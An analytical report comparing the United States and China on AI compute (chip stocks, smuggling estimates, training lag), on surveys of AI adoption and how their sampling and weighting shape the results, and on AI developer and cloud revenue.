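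The H100e unit measures a chip's theoretical peak speed. In practice, a chip spends some of its time waiting for data from memory, and good software reduces the waiting. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. When a model is answering users, memory speed often matters more, and Huawei's chips compare better on that measure. At the prices Epoch assumes, Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's newest chip but about the same memory speed per dollar. Epoch still thinks Huawei's chips perform below their H100e rating in practice, because Nvidia's software is much more mature.

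Compute comparisons also depend on the numerical precision used to rate chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China got no American chips, legally or otherwise, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China. The multiple depended on whether the think tank rated Nvidia's Blackwell chips on eight-bit or four-bit arithmetic.

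Analysts can also measure a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, estimates its power from the cooling equipment, and combines this with information about Huawei's chips. It estimates the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e, about 7% of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. This method works only for known sites. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Chinese totals built up from verified systems as lower bounds.

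### Owned, located or accessible

The next step is to assign each chip to a country, which can be the country that owns it, hosts it or uses it.

*AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to the companies that own them, even when other companies rent them. By this count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever the chips were, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none.

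Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where the chips go next. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026 and that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number.

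Access is the hardest to measure. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent advanced chips outside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) can only give a range for the amount, from the deals that have become public to all the capacity that cloud companies offer for rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses this capacity unless cloud companies are required to identify their customers.

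Some chips are hard to assign to a country. In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong waiting for shipment to the mainland, according to Reuters reporting summarised in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). Beijing had let in some H200s but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same arithmetic rating as an H100, so the stockpile equals about two thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026, measured in H100 equivalents.

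### Smuggled chips and the national ratio

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in the Chinese total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the amount of smuggled compute in two ways. On the export side, it adds up the quantities reported in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, then allows for false allegations and undetected cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each might handle. The first method gives a median of about 530,000 H100e and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

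The two methods give fairly similar results, but both depend on guesses. The researchers assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the chips leaving legitimate channels, partly because studies of tax evasion find a similar rate. Trade records offer a separate check. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China.

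Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The United States' 72% share comes to 14.4 million. China had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, so the ratio before counting smuggled chips was about 12 to 1.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | American total ÷ China's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 12 |
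| 290,000 (low estimate) | 1.5 million | 9.7 |
| 660,000 (median) | 1.9 million | 7.7 |
| 1.6 million (high estimate) | 2.8 million | 5.1 |

Nearly all the published national ratios fall inside this range. Epoch's shares imply about 7 to 1, the same as Wang's figure for the Hoover Institution in November 2026. IFP's *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (December 2026) puts the ratio at about 8 to 1, Parrack uses 9 to 1, and AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses 5 to 1. These figures don't really conflict, because uncertainty about smuggling alone is enough to produce all of them. IFP puts the ratio between the top five developers in each country higher, at about 10 to 1, probably because China's chips are spread across more companies.

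The ratios greater than 20 compare one year's production, and they suggest that the gap is widening. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. It found that even with that growth, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's computing power to 2%.

Estimates of China's chip production differ, probably because some include chips made with foreign memory. IFP calculated that a rule allowing sales of up to a million H200s would give Chinese laboratories about four times the compute that China could make itself in 2026, which implies domestic production equivalent to about a quarter of a million H200s. On Epoch's figures, Huawei alone will make nearly a million H100e. But Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside the processor.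 Epoch thinks that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's. That is roughly 230,000 H100e, close to the production implied by IFP's calculation.

### Production, spending and power as early signs

A country's current stock of chips predicts its future computing capacity less well than its supply of new chips does, because the stock grows so fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If the American stock grew at that rate and a rival with no chips matched American purchases, the rival would have 91% of the American stock after two years. Parrack's multiyear lead therefore lasts only while China can neither buy nor make enough chips. Wang thinks Chinese chips will need at least another decade to become competitive.

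Spending shows growth in computing capacity earlier than chip deliveries do. The Carnegie Endowment estimated in June 2026 that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion that year on computing clusters, roughly 2% of national output. By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The Chinese company Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion over three years, according to Brookings, or about $18 billion a year. That is a tenth of the average for the four American companies.

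This comparison understates the American lead because a dollar buys more computing power from Nvidia than from Huawei, but it also overstates the lead because a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia doesn't record them as capital spending. Spending still predicts compute very well, since most of the money goes on chips and the buildings that house them, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone will earn the money back.

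Electricity use is a poor measure of AI compute today. In 2024, data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours (TWh) in the United States and 140 TWh in China, according to *The Weakest Link*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. US data centres therefore used at most 1.7 times as much electricity as China's, but the United States has about eight times as much AI compute. Most of this electricity runs ordinary computing, such as websites and company databases. The world's AI hardware needed a little over 10 gigawatts (GW) in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Running day and night, 10 GW uses 88 TWh a year, while all the world's data centres used about 485 TWh in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026).

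Chinese chips also deliver less computing power per watt. The Horinger site has about 480 H100e per megawatt. OpenAI had about 900 per megawatt at the end of 2025, based on roughly 1.7 million H100e and 1.9 GW, although the two power figures may not cover the same equipment.

Electricity is more useful for forecasting how fast a country can add compute, and the forecast differs between the two countries. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres would use 1,000 TWh by 2030 under governments' stated policies. AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase, or some 390 TWh, which is equivalent to about 44 GW running continuously. The agency expects slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment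 By 2030* (November 2026). Projects planned in Texas and Northern Virginia already far exceed what the local grids can support, so adding up announced data centres overestimates future American compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also identifies power as the likely main constraint, since on past trends the largest AI supercomputer would need 9 GW by 2030.

China, by contrast, has far more electricity than its AI chips can use, even allowing for solar panels that produce nothing at night. Wang reports that it has added nearly 2,000 GW of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 GW in the United States. At Horinger's efficiency, all of China's AI chips would draw about 4 GW. A ranking by new generating capacity would have put China first while the United States was extending its lead in compute. Electricity would become a good predictor for China only if the country obtained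 many more chips. Wang thinks it would then have almost every other advantage.

### Seventeen months or seven?

If compute alone determined how good a country's models are, analysts could convert a ratio into a delay:

lag in years = ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in training compute)

Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold growth, an eightfold lead equals about 17 months (ln 8 ÷ ln 4.5 = 1.38 years), and at fourfold growth it equals 18 months. The growth rate seems to have held up, since OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

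The observed lag is only six to nine months. A ratio of between two and three would be enough to produce that.

Shared methods probably explain most of the difference. The 17-month calculation assumes that Chinese developers use methods as old as the American models they are matching. But developers in both countries publish research and learn from each other's releases. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by 2.8 each year. If both countries use the newest methods, then

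lag = ln 8 ÷ ln (4.5 × 2.8) = 0.82 years, or about ten months

A Chinese developer can match an American model from ten months ago because the Americans built it with fewer chips and worse methods than they have now.

American developers also use much of their compute to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving around a billion users and doing research and training. Comparable figures for Chinese developers are scarce. If Chinese developers put 80% of their compute into research and training, and American developers put in 50%, the eightfold lead in compute shrinks to a fivefold lead in compute for research and training (8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8), and the expected lag falls to between seven and eight months.

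Copying should shorten the lag a little more. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. A follower that knows which experiments worked can skip many of those that didn't, and distillation gives it some of the results directly.

Together these adjustments bring the predicted lag into line with the observed one. That isn't strong evidence that compute predicts the frontier, because the 80% is an assumption and a different figure would give a different lag. The calculation can be tested, though, because it implies that if American laboratories stopped publishing and kept their best models private, the lag should lengthen from ten months towards 17 even with no change in chips.

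Trends over time give less support to compute as a predictor. The United States took a larger share of new compute in early 2026 than its average since 2022, yet the lag has stayed at around seven months. The extra chips may not have affected released models yet.

Comparing companies within one country removes the effects of export controls and distance. Epoch's estimates for December 2025 are:

| Developer | Compute in use (H100e) |
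|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

DeepMind had an estimated one-third more compute than Anthropic, yet in October 2026 its best model trailed Anthropic's on Artificial Analysis's index. The estimates are uncertain enough that Anthropic may have had as much as DeepMind. Even so, compute seems to be mainly an entry requirement. Every leading developer has a lot of it, but the amount doesn't reliably predict how their models rank.

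How a country divides its chips also matters. *Why America Wins* argues that the American lead in models is small because dozens of companies and uses share the compute. OpenAI has 5 to 10% of the world's total and DeepSeek barely 1%. China's whole stock of about 1.9 million H100e is close to what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. A Chinese government that pooled every chip could therefore match the largest American developer for a time, but it would leave no chips for anyone else.

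### Does compute limit diffusion?

Chatbots and AI agents use compute whenever they run, so a shortage could slow the spread of AI through an economy as well as the training of models. Whether it does depends on how heavily people use AI.

China has enough compute for its whole population to make light use of AI. In 2025, OpenAI served about a billion users with roughly half its compute, or one H100e for every 1,150 users. China could provide the same service to its 1.4 billion people with about two thirds of its chips. Compute therefore does little to limit how many people use AI.

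If companies come to rely on agents that run all day, Chinese companies will run short of compute far sooner than American ones. The United States has about one H100e for every 11 employed people and China has one for every 390, because China has about an eighth of the compute and more than four times the workers. Parrack similarly argues that, with nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. If China put half its compute into research and one American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left for other uses ((9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5). If five laboratories each matched it, the United States would have 13 times as much left.

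This probably overstates the American advantage, because data centres in the United States serve customers worldwide. Better chips and software also let the same amount of compute do more work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute grew 2.6 times. Many uses, such as cameras that check welds, need little compute. Chan told Congress that China has concentrated on efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical products, partly because it lacks chips.

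Countries can also spread AI without owning much compute. Singapore has a tiny fraction of America's compute but one of the world's highest rates of AI use, and its people mostly use models from foreign companies. Renting compute seems to help adoption as much as owning it, as long as the owner keeps renting it out. Chinese companies can't count on being able to rent, so if compute does limit diffusion, the effect should appear first in China. Firms there would adopt AI about as often as American firms but use it for less work.

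## Surveys and usage data on AI adoption

Nobody appears to have asked representative samples of Chinese and American firms the same question, so it is hard to check whether Chinese firms adopt AI about as often as American ones but use it for less work. Estimates of the share of Chinese people who use AI range from 15% to 93%, and much of the disagreement about which country has adopted more depends on which estimate a writer uses.

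### Who is in the sample

Statistical agencies survey firms or households, consultancies question managers and employees, and technology companies count their own users. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of the best-known American sources, including Ramp, a business payments company. The highest adoption figure for Chinese employees comes from KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). ADP's *AI Usage Among Chinese Workers Significantly Exceeds the Global Average* (2026) reports a larger recent survey.

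| Source | Who is in the sample | What counts as use | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | Representative sample of American businesses | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8%, May 2026 |
| Eurostat, the EU's statistical office | EU firms with ten or more workers | Any of a list of AI technologies, such as text generation or image recognition | 20.0%, 2025 |
| China Internet Network Information Center | Chinese residents | Having used generative AI | 42.8%, December 2025 |
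| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function of the respondent's organisation | Nearly 90%, mid-2026 |
| Ramp | Over 85,000 American businesses that pay through Ramp | Paying for an AI product that month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| KPMG | Employees in 47 countries | Intentionally using AI at work | 93% in China, 2025 |
| ADP | 39,000 workers in 36 markets | Using AI several times a week | 73% in China, 50% worldwide, 2026 |
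| Microsoft | Activity on devices that report to Microsoft, scaled up to each country | Using an AI product | 26.3% in the United States, 15.4% in China, first half of 2025 |

The Census Bureau's figure is probably the most trustworthy in the table, but it depends heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services, so a plumber who used a chatbot for invoices could truthfully answer no. When it began asking about use in any business function, the rate rose from about 10% to about 17%. Joining the two series would make this change in wording look like rapid growth in adoption.

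Eurostat's 20.0% matches the American figure, but it leaves out firms with fewer than ten workers, which generally use AI less than large firms. This makes Europe look better in the comparison, while the greater age of Eurostat's figure makes it look worse. Eurostat is more useful for comparing EU members with each other, since they all ask the same question. In 2025, Denmark had the highest share of firms using AI, at 42%, and Romania the lowest, at about 5%. Denmark is also one of the countries where fewer people use AI than its income would suggest, so counting firms and counting people can give quite different impressions of the same country.

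The two estimates of generative AI use by the Chinese public differ by much more. The China Internet Network Information Center, a government-affiliated body, counted 602 million users at the end of 2025, while Microsoft's estimate for earlier that year implies about 150 million. Growth explains some of the gap, but the Chinese count had already reached 515 million in June. Microsoft starts from the activity it can observe, then adjusts for its share of devices and for how many people are online. This method probably undercounts Chinese users because they mostly use AI through apps such as Doubao and DeepSeek, often on phones, where Microsoft observes little activity. The Chinese count probably overstates regular use because it includes people who have only tried a chatbot.

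Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by task and, since 2025, by country. In the September 2025 edition, Americans used Claude about 3.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Singaporeans about 4.6 times as much. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the index can't be used to compare the United States with China, which is the comparison most analysts want.

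### Weighting firms or workers

Even if every firm answers honestly, the published adoption rate depends on whether the analyst counts firms or their workers. Suppose an economy has 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 500 workers each, and that 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones have adopted AI. The adoption rate is then 15% counted by firm, but about 52% counted by the share of workers those firms employ.

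- Nine small firms and six large ones have adopted, which is 15 firms out of 100, or 15%.
- Those firms employ 9 × 10 + 6 × 500 = 3,090 of the economy's 5,900 workers, or 52%.

The share of workers employed at firms that use AI can be much higher than the share who use it themselves. If half of all workers are at such firms, but only one in ten workers at each of them uses AI, about 5% of all workers use it.

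Some surveys also over-represent large firms, which can raise the adoption rate they report. The University of Hong Kong's *AI Adoption Survey* (2026) covered just over 100 senior executives, 44% of them from firms with more than 5,000 employees. If 60% of large firms and 10% of other firms used AI, a survey that drew 44% of its answers from large firms would report an adoption rate of 0.44 × 60% + 0.56 × 10% = 32%. McKinsey's sample has a similar tilt, since 36% of its respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights answers by each country's share of world GDP, which does not correct for firm size.

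The choice can also change which country leads. Suppose a second economy has the same firms, but 20% of the small ones and 30% of the large ones have adopted AI.

| | Small firms adopting | Large firms adopting | Share of firms | Share of workers in adopting firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 10% | 60% | 15% | 52% |
| Country B | 20% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Which of two countries leads in AI adoption can depend on whether the analyst counts firms or workers. This could easily be true of the United States and China, because one of Ding's main claims is that small Chinese firms lag. A survey of only large Chinese companies would miss that lag.

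### Three surveys with three different leaders

The surveys that CSIS compares disagree partly because they measure different things. In July 2024 the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes reported that 83% of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65% of American ones. But heise online's *Survey* reports that 24% of the American managers said their companies had integrated it, against 19% of the Chinese. NBC Connecticut's *China is leading on GenAI experimentation, but lags U.S. in implementation* adds that 64% of the Chinese companies were still running initial experiments. Since 64 and 19 add up to 83, the 83% figure evidently includes both groups. In the same survey, then, China leads by 18 points if experiments count as use, but trails by 5 if only integration does.

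McKinsey's March 2025 survey found nearly equal rates of AI use, 56% in Greater China and 57% in North America. In Greater China, 25% of respondents regularly used AI only for work and 31% used it both at work and at home. In North America, the figures were 15% and 42%. Each pair adds up to the region's total, so the totals appear to describe respondents' own habits, though people often cite them as company adoption rates.

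Microsoft estimates that the AI adoption rate is 26.3% in the United States and 15.4% in China. CSIS points out that China has 2.6 times as many users because its population is much larger. The adoption rate matters more for productivity per worker, while the number of users matters more to a company that wants customers or data.

Surveys of employees, by contrast, agree that Chinese respondents report using AI more than the world average. The consultancy BCG found that 87% of them used AI tools frequently, compared with 72% worldwide, according to China Daily (2025). In ADP's survey, the figures were 73% and 50%. These results can't be read as national rates, because such surveys tend to reach office workers with good internet connections more easily than farmhands or delivery riders. The surveys also compare China with the world average rather than with the United States.

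### How much firms use AI

A firm counts as an adopter however little it uses AI, but productivity gains depend on how much work AI does. For most technologies of the past two centuries, differences between countries in how much they use the technology have lasted much longer than differences in whether they use it. Suppose half of one country's firms adopt AI and use it for 5% of suitable tasks, while a fifth of another's adopt it and use it for 30%. If the firms are alike, AI does 2.5% of the suitable work in the first country and 6% in the second.

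Adoption rates also become less informative as they rise. Nearly nine in ten managers in McKinsey's survey report adoption, so the question can no longer distinguish high adopters from low ones.

Few sources measure intensity, and each has its own defects.

Frequency of use is the easiest measure to collect. In ADP's survey, 73% of Chinese workers used AI at least several times a week, against 50% worldwide, and 26% used it daily, against 20% worldwide. Daily users therefore made up about 36% of these regular users in China and 40% worldwide. China's advantage is in how many people use AI regularly, and it shrinks or disappears when comparing how often those people use it. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with chatbot adoption in China "broad" but "shallow", though it suggests that heavy users might be a sign of faster growth to come.

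How much workers rely on AI is harder to establish. PwC's *Global AI Performance Study China Report* (2026) found that employees of Chinese companies were generally cautious about acting on AI's suggestions and used them less in daily decisions than employees of the leading companies worldwide. A year earlier, 78% of KPMG's Chinese respondents admitted relying on AI output without checking it. The findings may differ because workers check less carefully on small matters than on large ones, or because the surveys reached different people.

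The amount a company spends on AI would measure its commitment better than whether it pays at all. Ramp can see how much each customer pays, but its headline index counts any payment above zero, so a $20 subscription has the same weight as a million-dollar contract. The index also misses free tools, which matter more in China, where most leading models are free to download.

The closest thing to a physical measure of AI use is the number of tokens, the chunks of text that models read and write. Liu Liehong, who heads China's National Data Administration, said in August 2025 that the country's daily use had passed 30 trillion tokens by the end of June, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. At about the same time, Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens a month, or about 33 trillion a day, so one American company was handling roughly as many tokens as the whole of China. The comparison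 is rough because Google's users are all over the world and its total includes the AI summaries that appear above search results without users requesting them. An AI agent can also use a million tokens on a job and fail, so token counts measure the work attempted rather than the work completed.

Token counts can also mislead if analysts confuse the country that made a model with the country that uses it. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one account, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by the leading models rose from almost nothing in late 2024 to roughly equal the American share in April 2026. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually technical and price-conscious. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) used web traffic instead and found that Chinese models' share of worldwide use rose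 only from 3% to 13%. Neither figure measures how much people in China use AI. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that much of this use was hard to track. When an American firm runs a Chinese model, it adds to Chinese models' share of use and to America's rate of adoption.

### Where 61% against 26% comes from

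*61% vs. 26%* (Tian, 2026), a September opinion article for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, presented these numbers as the key to the real AI divide between the United States and China. They match figures in *AI Development in the United States and China*, which the American research organisation RAND had published a month earlier. Those figures are not adoption rates, though they look like them without context.

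RAND researchers studied which Chinese and US firms develop AI and what they do with it. In their introduction, reproduced in Zhou (2026), *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, they criticize most claims about the two industries for relying on a few famous companies and on government plans. A Chinese digest by 刘 (2026), *美智库*, describes the method in detail. The researchers collected 26,629 candidate firms from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept the 1,181 that trained or built AI themselves, 743 in the United States and 438 in China. Language models with web search, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then looked up each firm and recorded its characteristics. People checked 25 randomly chosen firms, and the researchers dropped any characteristic on which the people and the model often disagreed.

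The researchers recorded the characteristics of AI developers without using a questionnaire. One characteristic was the physical form of a firm's products, and 61% of the American developers made only software, compared with 26% of the Chinese developers. A high percentage here does not indicate a lead in adoption. The researchers also excluded firms that only install or integrate other companies' AI, so a textile mill with a thousand AI cameras would be counted only if it had built the system itself.

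The table shows the main contrasts. The last two columns give the number of firms, calculated by multiplying RAND's percentages by the size of each sample and rounding to the nearest five. A firm can fall into several categories.

| | Share of US developers | Share of Chinese developers | US firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 61% | 26% | 455 | 115 |
| Health and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 210 | 75 |
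| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 110 | 130 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 110 | 115 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 55 |
| Self-driving vehicles | 7% | 14% | 50 | 60 |
| Ground robots | 16% | 24% | 120 | 105 |
| Humanoid robots | 2% | 12% | 15 | 55 |

The two countries have about the same number of developers in manufacturing, transport and energy, although the percentages make them look like opposites. The United States has several hundred more in software. Humanoid robots are the exception. The Chinese counts are minimums because the researchers relied mostly on English sources, and state-owned companies seldom describe their AI work in public. The researchers found nothing about the basic design of the models for 56% of the American firms and 68% of the Chinese ones. Every firm counts once, so the carmaker BYD has the same weight as a start-up with ten employees.

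The most useful finding on adoption may be who owns the developers. Of the Chinese firms, 56.6% belonged to a larger business group, compared with 28.8% of the American ones, and 16% built AI mainly for their parent companies, compared with 10%. *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives the AI teams of power companies, telecoms operators and carmakers as examples. A team inside the electricity grid operator doesn't need to find a customer, so its software probably has a better chance of being used. But this arrangement mostly helps large groups and does little for an independent workshop.

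### Robots in factories

Physical machines are easier to count than software use. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*, which takes the figure from Stanford HAI. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry body that collects the data, counted about 295,000 new robots in China out of 542,000 worldwide, and about 34,000 in the United States. China installed between eight and nine times as many robots as the United States that year, a wider gap than in robots already working, where China had five times as many.

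Whether China leads the United States in robots per worker depends on which workers are counted. The federation reported 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in China in 2023 and 295 in the United States. China had about 1.76 million factory robots that year, so a density of 470 implies only about 37 million manufacturing workers. China's 2023 economic census counted more than 100 million, which would put the density under 180, well below the American figure.

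Industrial robots don't necessarily use AI. Many repeat a fixed movement thousands of times a day, as they did in the 1990s. China's robot installations are better evidence that its factories are willing to invest in automation and have people who can run it, which should make it easier to add AI later. Humanoid robots do depend on AI, but there are still few of them. Asia Times reported in 2026 that Unitree, a leading Chinese maker, had built more than 5,000, less than 2% of the number of industrial robots China installed in 2024 alone.

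### Who spreads AI better?

Ding argued in 2024 that China had an "AI implementation gap". Most of the evidence concerned earlier technologies, because Ding reasoned that a country slow to adopt computers and cloud services would also be slow to adopt AI. China ranked 83rd in a United Nations agency's index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 over 85% of American firms used cloud computing, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had begun using data-based predictions to improve their work. Ding also thought censorship rules would slow the release of chatbots, and that China had too few people able to apply AI.

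Others see a Chinese advantage in deployment. Y. Tony Yang, who teaches at the same university as Ding, wrote in the Asia Times article that "America is building AI; China is deploying it." Brookings points to Chinese robotaxis, delivery vehicles and phones whose AI assistants can order food. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models let Chinese factories, logistics networks and robot makers deploy AI cheaply. A robotics commission set up by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, concluded in October 2026 that the United States leads in robotics innovation but isn't on track to lead in physical AI (*SCSP National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing Releases Preliminary Report*, 2026).

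Ding's evidence is old, and the part about industrial robots no longer holds because China now installs more of them than the rest of the world combined. Cloud use may also matter less now, since a firm can download an open-weight model and run it on its own server. Hundreds of millions of people have evidently used chatbots despite the rules on them.

But some recent evidence supports him. CSIS mentions China's low rate of cloud adoption as a continuing problem. In July 2025 Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the Chinese investment bank CICC had found that foreign makers of AI agents had about ten times the orders and revenue of Chinese ones, because their corporate customers had bigger IT budgets and better digital infrastructure. Agents are the kind of AI most likely to do whole jobs, so agent sales are a more relevant sign of intensity than chatbot use.

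Ding's opponents mostly count products on sale and robots installed, which are evidence of supply in industries where China was already strong. Ding had conceded that China can deploy a few technologies, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, at enormous scale. Robots and electric cars could be two more such technologies, while ordinary businesses such as dairies and insurance offices change little.

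Concentration in factories would still be worth a lot to China, where manufacturing is about a quarter of the economy, compared with about a tenth in the United States. If AI raised output by 4% in every factory in both countries, the gain would be about 1% of the economy in China and 0.4% in the United States. To match this, American firms would need an extra gain of less than 1% in the rest of the economy. Office work is therefore the more important contest for the United States, and the signs there modestly favour it.

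On present evidence, the United States probably uses AI more intensively in offices, and China is better prepared to use it in factories. The data don't show that either country is ahead overall. The most useful next step would be to ask a random sample of Chinese firms with 10 to 50 workers the Census Bureau's question, and how many of their staff had used AI that day. If Ding is right, the gap in AI use between those firms and China's largest companies should be much wider than the same gap in the United States.

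## Revenue, market share and productivity

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than the AI use that managers report in surveys. AI developers in the United States earn about ten times as much revenue as those in China, a much wider lead than adoption surveys show. But this gap is easy to misread, because Chinese companies charge far less and give many of their models away.

### American and Chinese AI revenue

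Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion and OpenAI's was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). 张's Chinese news article *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* lists Epoch AI's estimates of the main developers' annualized revenue in September.

| Developer | Country | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
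| Anthropic | United States | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | United States | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | China | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | China | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | China | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | China | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | China | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | China | $0.8 billion |

OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $105 billion, and the six Chinese companies earn $11 billion. Rhodium Group's Chinese total is almost the same, at $10.7 billion for seven developers, although China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) gives Rhodium's figure for DeepSeek as only $0.5 billion. 虎嗅网's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长* (2026) reports that Chinese revenue rose from $6 billion in March to nearly $13 billion in August. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from about $44 billion early in the year to $105 billion, so developers in both countries roughly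 doubled their revenue and the ratio between them hardly changed.

Annualised figures project a recent period over a whole year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, then adds the two. This method gave $81 billion at the end of October, while four times its third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. Estimates for OpenAI differ more. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September, but EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that it had stood at about $50 billion for two months. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, attributes part of the difference to accounting. The $20 billion gap is nearly twice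 what the six Chinese developers earn together.

When revenue is growing fast, annualised figures look large beside reported ones. Z.ai took in only $142 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Model Firm Z.ai’s API Sales Surge in First Half*.

The totals also omit Google, Microsoft and Meta on the American side, and Tencent and Baidu on the Chinese side. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover paid access to models on their clouds. LeadLeo Research Institute's *Where China's AI models really make money* argues that Chinese companies earn much of their AI income from cloud platforms, project contracts and the sale of computing time, which a count of model revenue can miss.

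Revenue comparisons also depend on how developers account for sales through resellers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $30, one developer might record $100 of revenue and another $70.

Cloud providers' revenue is much larger than developers'. Amazon's cloud division took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39% from about $33 billion a year earlier, when Alibaba's cloud division, the largest in China, took in about $5.6 billion. CSIS notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure. But most cloud customers still buy ordinary computing, and adding cloud revenue to developers' revenue would count some money twice. If Anthropic earns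 $100 from a customer and pays Amazon $40 for computing, the two companies report $140 in revenue from one $100 sale. Ehsan adds that some of the money Amazon and Alphabet invest in Anthropic comes back to them as cloud spending.

### Paying for the next chips

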